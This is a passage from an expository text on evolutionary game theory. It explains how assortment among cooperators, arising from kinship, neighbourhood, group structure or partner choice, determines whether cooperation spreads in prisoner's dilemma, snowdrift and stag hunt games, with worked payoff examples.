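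Cooperators can invade when the changed payoff for cooperating against a defector exceeds P, and they can keep defectors out when the changed payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls below R. The thresholds are the values of α at which these payoffs equal P and R, respectively. When both conditions hold, cooperation strictly dominates defection in the changed game.

Every actual meeting is still a dilemma. The changed entries, 3.4 and 1.2, are averages over meetings with different partners, and nobody ever receives them. For a similar reason, Iyer and Killingback find it more natural to think of assortment as directly changing a strategy's fitness than as changing the payoffs.

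### Snowdrift and stag hunt

The formulas also apply to other games, in which cooperators often need less assortment than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it gives each driver a benefit b and costs c in total, which they share if both shovel. With b = 3 and c = 1, two shovellers earn 2.5 each, a lone shoveller earns 2, and a driver who leaves the work to the other earns 3. If neither shovels, both get nothing.

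Rare cooperators can invade even under random matching, because shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The population then settles at 80 per cent cooperators. With α = 0.1, the share rises to about 91 per cent, and above α = 1/6 everyone cooperates. Iyer and Killingback give the general condition for full cooperation as α > c/(2b), which is half the threshold in the donation game with the same b and c.

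For the stag hunt, Bergstrom uses payoffs of 4 to each of two hunters who go after the stag, 0 to one who goes after it alone, and 3 to anyone who hunts hare. Stag hunters do better than hare hunters if their chance of meeting another stag hunter, p, is more than 75 per cent. Under random matching, they must therefore make up more than 75 per cent of the population at the start. With α = 0.4, they need only about 58 per cent, because p is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.75. Once α exceeds 0.75, stag hunters take over from any starting share above zero.

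| Game | Payoffs T, R, P, S | Random matching | Assortative matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (donation game) | 3, 2, 0, −1 | All defect | All cooperate if α > 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | All defect | Stable mixture for α between 1/3 and 1/2; all cooperate above 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 1, −1 | All defect | Starting share decides for α between 1/3 and 1/2; all cooperate above 1/2 |
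| Snowdrift | 3, 2.5, 0, 2 | 80 per cent cooperate | More cooperate as α rises; all cooperate above 1/6 |
| Stag hunt | 3, 4, 3, 0 | All cooperate if more than 75 per cent do at the start; otherwise all defect | Required starting share falls as α rises, to zero at 3/4 |

In some games, cooperators need less assortment when they are already common. Iyer and Killingback study a coordination game in which two people row a boat. With a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1.2, rowers who start as half the population need assortment α above 0.2, while rowers who start out very rare need about 0.47.

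More assortment helps cooperators at every x in all the games in the table. Cooney and colleagues show that this holds whenever players of both types earn at least as much with a cooperating partner as with a defecting one, and at least one type earns strictly more. They also give a counterexample, with payoffs R = 10, S = 1, T = 8 and P = 9, in which a defector earns more with another defector than with a cooperator. When cooperators exceed 90 per cent of the population in this game, more assortment shrinks their lead, because the few defectors meet each other more often.

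### Hamilton's rule when costs vary

A game with payoffs like 5, 3, 1 and 0 has no single benefit b or cost c to put into Hamilton's rule, and biologists disagree about what follows from this. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* describes one camp that considers the rule completely general and another that considers it almost always wrong. A recent explanation is that the two camps define costs and benefits differently.

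One definition takes them from a regression. We record everyone's payoff, whether they cooperated and whether their partner did, and then fit the formula

payoff = constant − c × (own cooperation) + b × (partner's cooperation),

where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, discuss the claim that with b and c defined this way, an exact version of rb > c holds even if payoffs aren't additive. For 5, 3, 1, 0 and α = 0.4, the fitted values are:

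| Share of cooperators | Fitted c | Fitted b | c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.29 | 3.71 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 1.43 | 3.57 | 0.40 |
| Close to 1 | 1.71 | 3.29 | 0.52 |

The ratio c/b is below 0.4 when cooperators are rare, equal to 0.4 at the stable mixture and above 0.4 when they are common. Hamilton's rule therefore gives the right direction of change at every x. But the fitted b and c change with x and α, although the game's payoffs stay the same.

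*Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* defends the rule in a similar way. It shows that one can rewrite any symmetric game as an additive one without changing the effect of selection, as long as the new game's payoffs are allowed to depend on how common each strategy is.

The rule is general in this sense, but much less useful for predicting outcomes. In this game, cooperators stop at one third of the population even when b and c, measured in a population of defectors, satisfy rb > c and so suggest that cooperators will take over completely. By contrast, the two thresholds depend only on the payoffs and predict the outcome for any constant α.

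### When individuals can cooperate a little

In all these games a player either cooperates or defects, but many kinds of help come in degrees. A vampire bat, for example, can share part of a blood meal with a roost mate. Iyer and Killingback therefore also let individuals choose how much to invest in helping. An investment of z lowers the giver's payoff by C(z) and raises the partner's by B(z).

They start with a population in which everyone invests z and add a few mutants who invest a slightly different amount. A mutant meets another mutant with probability α and otherwise meets a resident. If mutants who invest slightly more do better than the residents, the population's investment rises, and it keeps changing in small steps until no further change pays. In the donation game, investing slightly more pays when

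αB′(z) > C′(z),

where the primes denote the extra benefit and extra cost of a little more investment. If benefits and costs are both proportional to z, this is the familiar α > c/b, and investment goes to the maximum or to zero.

The result changes if the first bit of help has little cost and each further bit has a higher cost and a smaller benefit. Iyer and Killingback use B(z) = 2z − z² and C(z) = z². Investment then rises as long as α(2 − 2z) > 2z and settles at z = α/(1 + α), which is above zero for any positive α. With α = 0.25, everyone ends up investing 0.20, and with α = 0.5, about 0.33. Everyone would do best if all invested 0.50.

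If individuals in this example could invest only 0.50 or nothing, the benefit would be 0.75 and the cost 0.25. Cooperation would then need α above 1/3, and would disappear at α = 0.25. When individuals can invest less, the same α sustains an investment of 0.20 and an average payoff of 0.32, out of a possible 0.50. A threshold of c/b can therefore come partly from the assumption that help is all or nothing. This result depends on the first bit of help costing almost nothing. If its cost is substantial, α must still exceed the ratio of marginal cost to marginal benefit at zero, C′(0)/B′(0), before investment can grow from zero.

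Assortment can also stop a population from splitting into high and low investors in a continuous version of the snowdrift game, where both players benefit from their combined investment but each bears the cost of only their own. With some cost and benefit functions, a randomly matched population first settles on one level of investment and then splits, with the low investors benefiting from the others' work. In one of Iyer and Killingback's examples, investment under random matching approaches 0.25 before the population splits. At α = 0.2, investment approaches 0.75, and at higher α the population no longer splits.

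Iyer and Killingback found the same pattern in a game about a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, where cooperating means taking less. Individuals took less as α rose, and above about 0.3 the population no longer divided into heavy and light users. They regard this as perhaps their most significant result and conjecture that it holds much more widely. The evidence so far comes from particular cost and benefit functions in these two games, and from earlier work that found the same effect of relatedness in a snowdrift game with more than two players.

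### Small populations, larger groups and a changing index

The thresholds apply to large populations, in which chance plays no part. In a small population without new mutations, one type eventually dies out by chance, so even a stable mixture does not last forever. We can then ask whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

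Allen and Nowak, in *Games among relatives revisited*, studied finite populations whose members interact more often with siblings than with others. Their analytical results on this comparison hold when payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction. Cooney and colleagues removed that restriction with a model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, and fitness rises exponentially with average payoff. In their formula, the lone cooperator has the better chance when

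α > (T + P − R − S)/(T + R − P − S).

This is also the condition for cooperators to earn more than defectors when each type is half the population. For the donation game, the threshold it gives is again c/b. It is 3/7, or about 0.43, both for the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and for the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1, although the two behave very differently in a large population.

To simplify the mathematics, Cooney and colleagues let an individual be its own partner in a random meeting. If we rule this out, cooperators need slightly more assortment. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold in the donation game rises from 0.33 to 0.34 in a population of 100 and to 0.40 in a population of 10.

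Larger groups are a bigger problem for the formulas, but one index is still enough if each cooperator adds the same amount to everyone's payoff. The index α is then the share of cooperators among a cooperator's group-mates minus the share among a defector's. Suppose a cooperator in a group of five gives up 1 and every member, including the cooperator, receives 0.5. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other four members' payoffs by 2 in total, so cooperators spread when α exceeds 0.5/2 = 0.25.

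If the benefit is not proportional to the number of cooperators, two populations with the same index can have opposite outcomes. Suppose groups of three produce a benefit only if all three members cooperate, and cooperators are rare. In one population, 30 per cent of cooperators are in groups made up entirely of cooperators and the rest are alone among defectors. In another, 60 per cent of cooperators have exactly one cooperating group-mate and the rest have none. In both, an average of 30 per cent of a cooperator's group-mates cooperate and almost none of a defector's do, so α is 0.3. Cooperators in the first population sometimes receive the benefit, and they spread if it is large enough. In the second they never receive it, so cooperating only lowers their fitness.

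*Group selection* (2009) proves a general result of this kind. Calculations based on relatedness work for models equivalent to public goods games with regular, additive benefits, but can fail for other models. Cooney and colleagues note that for those other models, we need to know how often each mix of cooperators and defectors occurs in a group.

All the thresholds for large populations assume that α stays constant as x changes. If α varies, we have to compare the threshold for invasion with the value of α when cooperators are rare, and the threshold for keeping defectors out with its value when cooperators are common. Bergstrom states the conditions for stability in this form. In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b, but α could exceed c/b when cooperators are common and not when they are rare. A cooperating population would then be stable, but cooperators could not invade a population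 of defectors.

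## Assortment from kinship, place and group

Whether cooperation can spread from a few cooperators depends on the source of their assortment. Assortment can arise even if nobody chooses a partner, because siblings grow up together, offspring settle near their parents, and small groups stay together for a while. We can calculate α for each case, but α alone does not always determine whether cooperation spreads.

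### Siblings

Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, worked out how often a rare gene meets copies of itself among brothers and sisters. Each individual carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Nearly everyone has two copies of the ordinary variant, a, and defects against siblings. A mutant variant, A, is dominant, so a single copy makes its carrier cooperate. The index follows in four steps:

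1. Because A is rare and mates pair up without regard to it, a carrier (Aa) almost certainly mates with a non-carrier (aa).
2. The aa parent can only pass on a. The Aa parent passes on A half the time, so each child has an even chance of being a cooperator.
3. Each child gets a fresh draw. A cooperator's sibling therefore also cooperates with probability 1/2, which makes p = 1/2.
4. Nearly all defectors come from families without A, so q is close to zero.

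The index for a rare dominant gene is therefore 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, the mutants' average payoff is 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5, while everyone else's is 0. In an asexual species, sisters are copies of their mother, so the index is 1. Among ordinary siblings, the behaviour that lasts is the one that would be best if a sibling had an even chance of imitating it, a rule Bergstrom calls "semi-Kantian".

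When each child instead copies one parent at random, the index stays at 1/2 however common cooperators are, because two siblings always have an even chance of copying the same parent. Bergstrom later calculated the index for other kinds of inheritance, including one in which children sometimes copy a stranger. If each child does so one time in ten, both siblings copy a parent 81 per cent of the time, and the index falls to about 0.41.

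Suppose instead that A is recessive, so that only individuals with two copies cooperate. While A is rare, almost all cooperators have two Aa parents, whose children are AA, Aa and aa in the proportions 1:2:1. An AA child's sibling is therefore AA with probability 1/4, which is the index measured by behaviour. This is below the threshold of 1/3 for b = 3 and c = 1, and cooperators earn −0.25, while everyone else earns 0.

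The gene still spreads, because half of the A copies in these families are in Aa children, who do not help but sometimes have an AA sibling who helps them. These children earn 0.75 on average, which brings the average payoff over all copies of A in these families to 0.25. In the donation game, a recessive gene for cooperation needs b > 2c to spread, as a dominant one does.

In other games, dominant and recessive genes can fare differently. With T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0, a dominant gene for defection just fails to invade a population of cooperating siblings. A recessive one succeeds because, in the families where it is expressed, its copies earn 3.125 on average, compared with 3 in families where everyone cooperates. Testing only dominant mutants would therefore wrongly classify this population as stable.

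### Neighbours

Imitation can make neighbours behave alike even when they are unrelated. Bergstrom describes a model he developed with Oded Stark in which farmers live along a road around a lake and play a prisoner's dilemma with the neighbour on each side. Each farmer's son copies whoever earned the most among his father and his father's two neighbours. Cooperators persist if they live in runs of three or more and defectors live in runs of two or more.

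The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why. If runs of three cooperators and two defectors repeat around the lake, a cooperator in the middle of a run earns 4 from his two games, a cooperator at the edge earns 1, and each defector earns 3. The son of an edge cooperator sees payoffs of 1, 4 and 3 and copies the man who earned 4, so he cooperates. The son of a defector sees 3, 3 and 1, so he defects. The arrangement of cooperators and defectors therefore stays the same from one generation to the next.

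In this pattern p is 2/3 and q is 1/2, so α is only 1/6, half the threshold c/b. Defectors earn more on average, 3 against 2. Defection would spread if the sons compared average earnings around the whole lake, but it doesn't because they look only at their neighbours. Longer runs raise α, which reaches 0.8 with runs of ten cooperators and ten defectors. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked added rare random mutations to a similar circle and found that cooperators then make up at least 60 per cent of the population in the long run, which is their share in the three-and-two pattern.

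Local reproduction also creates clusters, since offspring that stay near their birthplace live among relatives. Biologists call such a population viscous. But relatives who live together may compete for the same food and nesting sites. If an individual helps a neighbour whose offspring then push out its own, this competition may cancel the benefit of helping.

Kanwal and Gardner (2022) calculate both effects in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*. Their model population consists of many patches, each with room for n asexual breeders. The young help others in their patch, which lowers their own chance of survival. Some then move to another patch, and the survivors in each patch compete for its n places.

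With n = 10 and safe dispersal, relatedness is 0.1 if all the young leave, because a tenth of each individual's patch mates are still its sisters at the time of helping. If only 10 per cent leave, relatedness rises to 0.37, because neighbouring mothers are often related too. Selection favours help up to a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.1 in both cases, although one would expect a limit of 0.37 in the second. In general the limit is 1/n, whatever the rate of dispersal. Peter Taylor had proved this for safe dispersal, and Kanwal and Gardner show that it also holds when moving is dangerous.

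The gain disappears because the number of places is fixed. Help lets more young survive on a patch, but most of them stay and compete with the helper's relatives. When fewer young leave, neighbours are more closely related, but more of the competition also falls on kin.

The cancellation depends on every individual having the same chance of leaving its patch. Kanwal and Gardner let that chance depend on crowding and find that selection favours a pattern in which every patch keeps the same number of young and the rest leave. Extra survivors then do not crowd out relatives. With n = 10 and half of all migrants dying on the way, help can spread at cost-to-benefit ratios of up to about 0.37 instead of 0.1. Simulations of 50,000 breeders agreed with the calculations.

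Whether altruism spreads also depends on how its benefits vary with what group members do. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, argue that researchers are pessimistic about altruism spreading under migration because they have mainly studied pairs and additive public goods. In their model, altruism that depends on what others in the group do can spread when rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates.

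On networks, whether cooperation spreads can depend on the order of births and deaths. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) compares two rules on networks whose members all spend the same total time with their neighbours. Under one of them, the death-birth rule, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with better chances for those who earned more. If selection is weak and the network is large, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, this condition holds on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

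When neighbours are unequal, the relevant quantity is an effective number of neighbours, which accounts for how individuals divide their time and gives most weight to those with few close contacts. One well-connected hub therefore need not hurt cooperation. In a large wheel-shaped network, where the hub is linked to everyone on the rim, the effective number is still about 2.

Under the birth-death rule, individuals across the whole network compete to reproduce, and the winner's offspring replaces one of its neighbours. Cooperation now loses at every benefit-to-cost ratio b/c, because competition between neighbours cancels the whole benefit of assortment. A neighbour that receives help is more likely to reproduce, and its offspring may then replace the helper.

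*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) traces the difference to whether a cooperator competes with the individuals it helps. Under the death-birth rule, the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it, and they tend not to be neighbours of each other. The birth-death rule can also support cooperation if payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. An index measured from who meets whom contains no information about who competes with whom, so it cannot capture these effects.

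### Groups that form, grow and remix

In Bergstrom's simplified version of John Maynard Smith's 1964 haystack model, two randomly chosen mice settle each haystack and their descendants breed there asexually all summer. At harvest the haystacks disappear, the mice mix, and random pairs settle new haystacks the next year. Mice are either timid or aggressive. In a mixed haystack the timid line dies out, but a haystack of only timid mice produces 1 + K times as many descendants as one of only aggressive mice.

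A timid founder's payoff depends on its co-founder, so we can treat the whole summer as one game between the two founders. If K is below 1, this game is a prisoner's dilemma and the aggressive mice take over. If K is above 1, it is a stag hunt, and timid mice increase once they make up more than 1/K of the population, even though founders pair up at random.

Bergstrom proves a general version, which he calls the "Iron Rule of Selfishness". If founders come together at random and their payoffs over the group's whole life form a prisoner's dilemma, only a population of defectors is stable. Cooperation therefore needs either assortment among founders or a group life that changes their payoffs so that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

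Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel showed in 1976 how group size and the time groups spend apart can cause such a change. In their model, N random founders start each group. A share x of cooperators raises every member's growth rate by bx, but cooperating lowers a cooperator's own growth rate by c, so defectors always grow faster than cooperators within a group. A cooperator gets back only b/N from its own contribution. If groups remix quickly, cooperators win when b/N > c and defectors win when b/N < c.

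If groups stay together long enough, a population of cooperators can resist defectors even when b/N < c. A defector who joins a group of cooperators does well at first, but its descendants gradually fill the group and slow its growth. Meanwhile the groups made up only of cooperators keep growing at full speed. Solving the model for b = 3 and c = 1 gives the time groups must stay together before a lone defector does worse than the cooperators elsewhere:

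| Founders per group | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4.1 |

With ten founders, the lone defector's descendants make up about 65 per cent of its group by that time. Larger groups need a longer separation because a single defector takes longer to ruin them. But a long separation doesn't help the first cooperators, because one cooperator among nine defectors never catches up. Defection therefore also remains stable.

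There is no assortment among the founders in this model. But if all lines grew equally fast, two members of an established group would descend from the same founder with probability 1/N and otherwise from two random founders, as in the two-pool model with α = 1/N. Bergstrom accepts that the model can be described either as random founders playing a lifelong game that is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, or as relatives playing a prisoner's dilemma at each moment.

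Real groups also exchange members and die out at different times. In models with these features, cooperation lasts more easily when few individuals found each group, migration is rare, and groups full of defectors are much more likely to go extinct. But migration may also bring similar individuals together. *On the Evolutionary Edge of Migration as an Assortative Mating Device* (2016) explores this possibility in a haystack-type model.

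### Changing ties and inherited markers

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) models assortment that arises because a network adjusts almost at once to how its members behave. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a tie is the average of the two individuals' levels. Two full cooperators have a tie of strength 1, a full cooperator and a full defector have one of strength 1/2, and two full defectors have no tie. Individuals gradually move towards the levels of neighbours who earn more.

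This helps cooperators by giving them more meetings, not by raising α. Suppose half the population cooperates fully and half defects. Two thirds of a cooperator's meetings are with cooperators, and so are all of a defector's meetings, because defectors have no ties with each other. α is therefore 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Cooperators have three times as many meetings as defectors in this example. In general, they earn more than defectors if their share of the population exceeds c/(b − c), which is a quarter when b = 5 and c = 1.

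As individuals imitate each other, everyone ends up at the same level of cooperation. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls during this process if b is at least 3c and the starting share of cooperators lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). The factor of three comes from the ties. Once levels are nearly equal, someone who cooperates slightly more bears a higher cost in existing meetings and also gains extra meetings, each with its own cost and benefit, so the change raises their payoff only if b > 3c. When Russell and colleagues add random variation in behaviour, their simulated populations can drift towards more cooperation, while populations with fixed, equal ties drift towards defection.

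In *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026), individuals meet at random, but cooperators help selectively. Each individual inherits a strategy and a set of visible traits. Each trait has a limited number of values arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. Defectors never help, while cooperators always help partners with identical traits and help others less often the more their traits differ.

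Similar traits are useful because they suggest a recent common ancestor, and so a shared strategy. The minimum b/c ratio for cooperation falls as cooperators discriminate more sharply and as the number of traits grows. It rises when strategies mutate more often, since an individual with similar traits is then less likely to be a cooperator. Even with perfect discrimination and very many traits, b/c must exceed 2.2 if each generation has on average one strategy mutation and two trait mutations.

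An intermediate mutation rate for the traits is best. If traits rarely mutate, individuals look alike even when their common ancestor lived long ago. If traits mutate very fast, unrelated individuals often share them by chance, because the number of possible trait values is limited. Kroumi shows that this second problem does not arise when the number of possible values is unlimited.

### Is every route to cooperation assortment?

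Iyer and Killingback hold that kin selection, reciprocity, networks and groups all work through assortment. Kroumi likewise lists repeated interaction among the sources of assortment. If this is right, a result about α should apply to many mechanisms. This is Iyer and Killingback's main reason for studying α in its own right. By contrast, *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) treats assortment of genotypes and responsiveness to others' behaviour as separate concepts and examines how they are related.

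Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Clustered cooperators on a network lose under the birth-death rule, and Russell and colleagues' cooperators can do well with a negative index. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) challenges the claim more directly, with a model that produces cooperation without any assortment by strategy.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, members of a very large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each player sees a small random sample of their partner's past actions towards others. Most players try to maximise their long-run payoffs, but a few follow fixed strategies. Heller and Mohlin include these few because large populations probably always contain some, and because several earlier explanations of cooperation among strangers fail when they are present.

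Cooperation can last if players see at least two of a partner's past actions and defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no defections and defects against one with two or more. If the sample shows one defection, players defect some of the time. The game with payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1 meets the payoff condition, because defecting gains 2 against a defector and 1 against a cooperator.

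With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. Players therefore have most reason to exploit partners whose records suggest they will cooperate, and only universal defection is stable. The donation game, where the two gains are equal, is exactly on the boundary between this case and the reverse. Heller and Mohlin also find that cooperation can be stable in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only what a partner did to people who cooperated. Defecting against a defector then doesn't affect a player's record.

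A defender of the claim can reply that actions are still correlated. A habitual defector meets the same people as everyone else, but they see its record and defect against it. Someone who usually cooperates therefore receives more cooperation than someone who usually defects, and p − q is positive if we compute it from actions instead of strategies.

The reply is correct, but it changes the claim. For siblings, the correlation comes from a shared parent, and a child who switched to defection would not change its sibling's behaviour. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a player's past actions cause later partners to cooperate or defect, so a player who switches to defection receives less cooperation later. Cooperation survives in this model because it is in each player's long-run interest, even if cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners.

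When broadened to cover both cases, the claim becomes the accounting condition that cooperators can outdo defectors in the donation game only if they receive enough extra help to cover the cost of helping. This still explains why a larger benefit does not help cooperators if defectors receive just as much of it. But it cannot predict which games will sustain cooperation. In the two-pool model with α = 0.4, a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1, 0 but not if they are 4, 3, 1, −1. When players instead respond to each other's records, only the second game can sustain full cooperation.

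## Assortment from choosing partners

Siblings and neighbours end up together without choosing each other. But people and some animals look over possible partners and turn some down, so cooperators who recognise each other might create their own assortment. How much this helps them depends on how well they can tell candidates apart and on whether a candidate has to agree to the match.

### Picking from a sample

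Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza called assortment that comes from choosing partners "selective assortment". In the version that Izquierdo and colleagues analyse, a player looking for a partner draws k random members of the population and sees their strategies. If any of them share its strategy, it picks one of those. Otherwise it picks at random. When k = 1, the player has no choice, so matching is random.

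Each candidate is a defector with probability 1 − x, so a cooperator finds nothing but defectors in its sample with probability (1 − x)^k. A defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k candidates cooperate. The two matching probabilities are therefore

p = 1 − (1 − x)^k and q = x^k,

and the average payoffs are

π(C) = R − (1 − x)^k (R − S) and π(D) = P + x^k (T − P).

As k grows, a cooperator's payoff approaches R and a defector's approaches P in any mixed population, because almost everyone finds a partner of their own type.

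With two candidates, the index is 1 − (1 − x)² − x² = 2x(1 − x). In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors when the index exceeds 1/3, which requires x to be between about 0.21 and 0.79.

| Share of cooperators x | Index α | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.43 | 0.03 |
| 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
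| 0.79 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.97 | 2.43 |

If cooperators start below 21 per cent of the population, they die out. If they start above that, the population moves to 79 per cent cooperators and stays there, with everyone earning about 1.87 out of a possible 2. With ten candidates, cooperators gain over a wider range, from about 4 to 96 per cent, and the stable mixture is again at the upper end.

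The index is largest when the population is evenly split, where it equals 1 − 2^(1−k). With two candidates (k = 2) this maximum is 1/2, so cooperators never gain if the cost of helping is at least half the benefit. With four candidates it is 7/8, so cooperators can gain whenever the cost is below 7/8 of the benefit.

However large k is, the range never reaches 0 or 1. A lone defector among cooperators sees only cooperators in its sample, picks one and earns 3, while the cooperators earn 2. This is true at any sample size, so full cooperation is never stable in a prisoner's dilemma under this rule. A rare cooperator usually finds only defectors in its sample. If one individual in a thousand cooperates, a sample of ten contains a cooperator about 1 per cent of the time, and a cooperator earns about −0.97. Unlike a rare cooperator in the two-pool model, it has no guaranteed chance of meeting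 its own type.

Rare cooperators also fail in both of the other prisoner's dilemmas, though in the two-pool model they could invade one of them at α = 0.4. With two candidates to choose from, cooperators gain when their share is between about 0.23 and 0.63 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and between about 0.37 and 0.77 in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1.

Stag hunters benefit more from selective assortment. A lone hare hunter among them earns less than they do, so stag hunters can take over the whole population once they are common enough. Under random matching, they must start above 75 per cent of the population. The threshold falls to 50 per cent with two candidate partners and about 13 per cent with ten.

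The result for full cooperation depends on which meetings count. Izquierdo and colleagues count only the payoff from meetings that a player starts. In the stable mixture with k = 2, defectors start nearly four times as many mixed meetings as cooperators do, but the model leaves out the harm to the cooperators they pick. It also leaves out what cooperators gain when other cooperators pick them. If we count everything a player earns, whoever started the meeting, full cooperation is stable. A lone defector among cooperators still earns 3 from the partner it picks, but nobody picks it. A cooperator picks one partner and on average one other cooperator picks it, so it earns 4. Rare cooperators still fail, because they hardly ever find each other.

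### Defectors want cooperators too

The sampling rule has defectors choose other defectors, which is odd because a defector earns 3 with a cooperator and nothing with another defector. As Sobkowicz points out, everyone in a prisoner's dilemma would rather have a cooperator as a partner.

Suppose both types pick a cooperator whenever their sample contains one. Then p and q are both 1 − (1 − x)^k, so the index is zero and defectors earn c more than cooperators at every x, as they do under random matching. Larger samples improve both types' chances of getting a cooperator equally, so they give cooperators no advantage over defectors.

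Cooperators must be able to refuse partners as well as choose them. If a match needs the consent of both sides and everyone's type is visible, cooperators accept only each other. Defectors would prefer to match with cooperators but can match only with other defectors. The assortment index is then 1 in any mixed population, and cooperators spread from any starting share.

### Imperfect signals

Types are rarely that visible. Bergstrom therefore modelled voluntary matching with cues that are only partly informative, such as a reputation, someone's manner or the result of a psychological test. Each individual looks like a cooperator or like a defector. Let g be the fraction of cooperators who look like cooperators, and h the fraction of defectors who look like defectors. Those who look like cooperators pair with each other, which leaves those who look like defectors to pair among themselves.

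Write A for the share of true cooperators among those who look like cooperators, and B for their share among those who look like defectors. A cooperator then has a cooperating partner with probability gA + (1 − g)B, and a defector with probability (1 − h)A + hB. Subtracting gives

α = (g + h − 1)(A − B).

(Sobkowicz's restatement has a plus sign between A and B. It must be a misprint, because the index would not then fall to zero at x = 1, as his paper reports that it does.)

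Suppose appearances are right 90 per cent of the time for both types. In an evenly split population, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, so the index is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With b = 3 and c = 1, the share of cooperators grows when it is between about 8 and 92 per cent, and the upper value is stable. If appearances are right only 75 per cent of the time, the index never exceeds 0.25 and defectors take over from any starting share. Cooperation can persist in this game only if appearances are right more than about 79 per cent of the time.

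The index falls to zero at both ends because, when one type is rare, misidentified members of the common type outnumber it, even if the signal is usually right. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 individuals cooperate and that appearances are right 90 per cent of the time. Then 99 cooperators look like defectors, as do 9 of the 10 defectors. A defector who looks like one is matched within this group, and so still has a cooperating partner about 92 per cent of the time. When only 10 of the 1,000 cooperate, the 9 who look like cooperators are pooled with 99 defectors who look the same, so most of their partners defect.

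Brush, Brannstrom and Dieckmann (2018) studied populations in which some players discriminate using what they know of others' reputations. They found that giving these discriminators more information can make defection worse, and that cooperation is harder to stabilise when gathering and storing information reduces a player's payoff. They also found that negative assortment can promote cooperation under some conditions, which could not happen in the donation game if every player either always cooperated or always defected.

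### Players who know their own type

Under Bergstrom's rule, cooperators who look like defectors join the pool of rejected players and accept any partner they find there. Sobkowicz objects that a player knows its own type even if others misread it, so a cooperator who looks like a defector has no more reason than any other cooperator to accept an apparent defector. Defectors can accept anyone, since they get nothing from a defecting partner and would also get nothing alone.

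Under these rules, two cooperators play together only if both look like cooperators. A recognisable defector can play only with other defectors. A defector in disguise can play with anyone, including cooperators who look like defectors and have no other possible partners.

This changes what happens when defectors are rare. In Bergstrom's version, a recognisable defector could exploit the cooperators among the rejects, but now those cooperators refuse it. With 90 per cent accuracy, a lone defector gets a cooperating partner only when it passes for a cooperator, one time in ten, and so earns 0.3 on average. Nine tenths of the cooperators find each other and earn 2, while the rest stay single and earn nothing. Cooperators therefore average 1.8, so defectors can't invade.

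Sobkowicz finds that the index now rises steadily with x, from zero when cooperators are very rare to g + h − 1 when nearly everyone cooperates. The stable mixture disappears. If the signals are accurate enough, given the game's costs and benefits, the population ends up with all cooperators or all defectors, depending on its initial mix. If g + h is below 1, defectors are taken for cooperators more often than cooperators are, so the index is negative and only defection is stable.

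Sobkowicz's payoff formula wrongly treats every cooperator without a cooperating partner as having played with a defector, although some of them have not played at all. In the example above, the formula gives cooperators 1.7 instead of 1.8. The error does not change which populations are stable here, but it does change the starting share that cooperators need.

A cooperator who looks like a defector could also infer that an offer from someone who looks like a cooperator must come from a disguised defector, since a real cooperator would not make an offer to an apparent defector. Sobkowicz mentions this argument but leaves it out of the model. Including it would protect these cooperators from exploitation but leave them without partners.

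Cooperation doesn't get started in either version. When cooperators are very rare, almost everyone who looks like a cooperator is a defector, and a cooperator who accepts such partners loses c and gets nothing in return.

Bergstrom and Sobkowicz both treat behaviour as fixed, but if players can change what they do, sorting also gives them an incentive to cooperate. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* describes groups that admit people according to how much they have cooperated before. Defectors have to team up with each other unless they reform, in which case they can move up into a more productive group. The paper also analyses how imperfect information about past behaviour threatens this arrangement.

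### What keeps players choosy

Recognising defectors takes effort, and the effort pays only if there are defectors to avoid. Success may therefore undermine the sorting that produced it.

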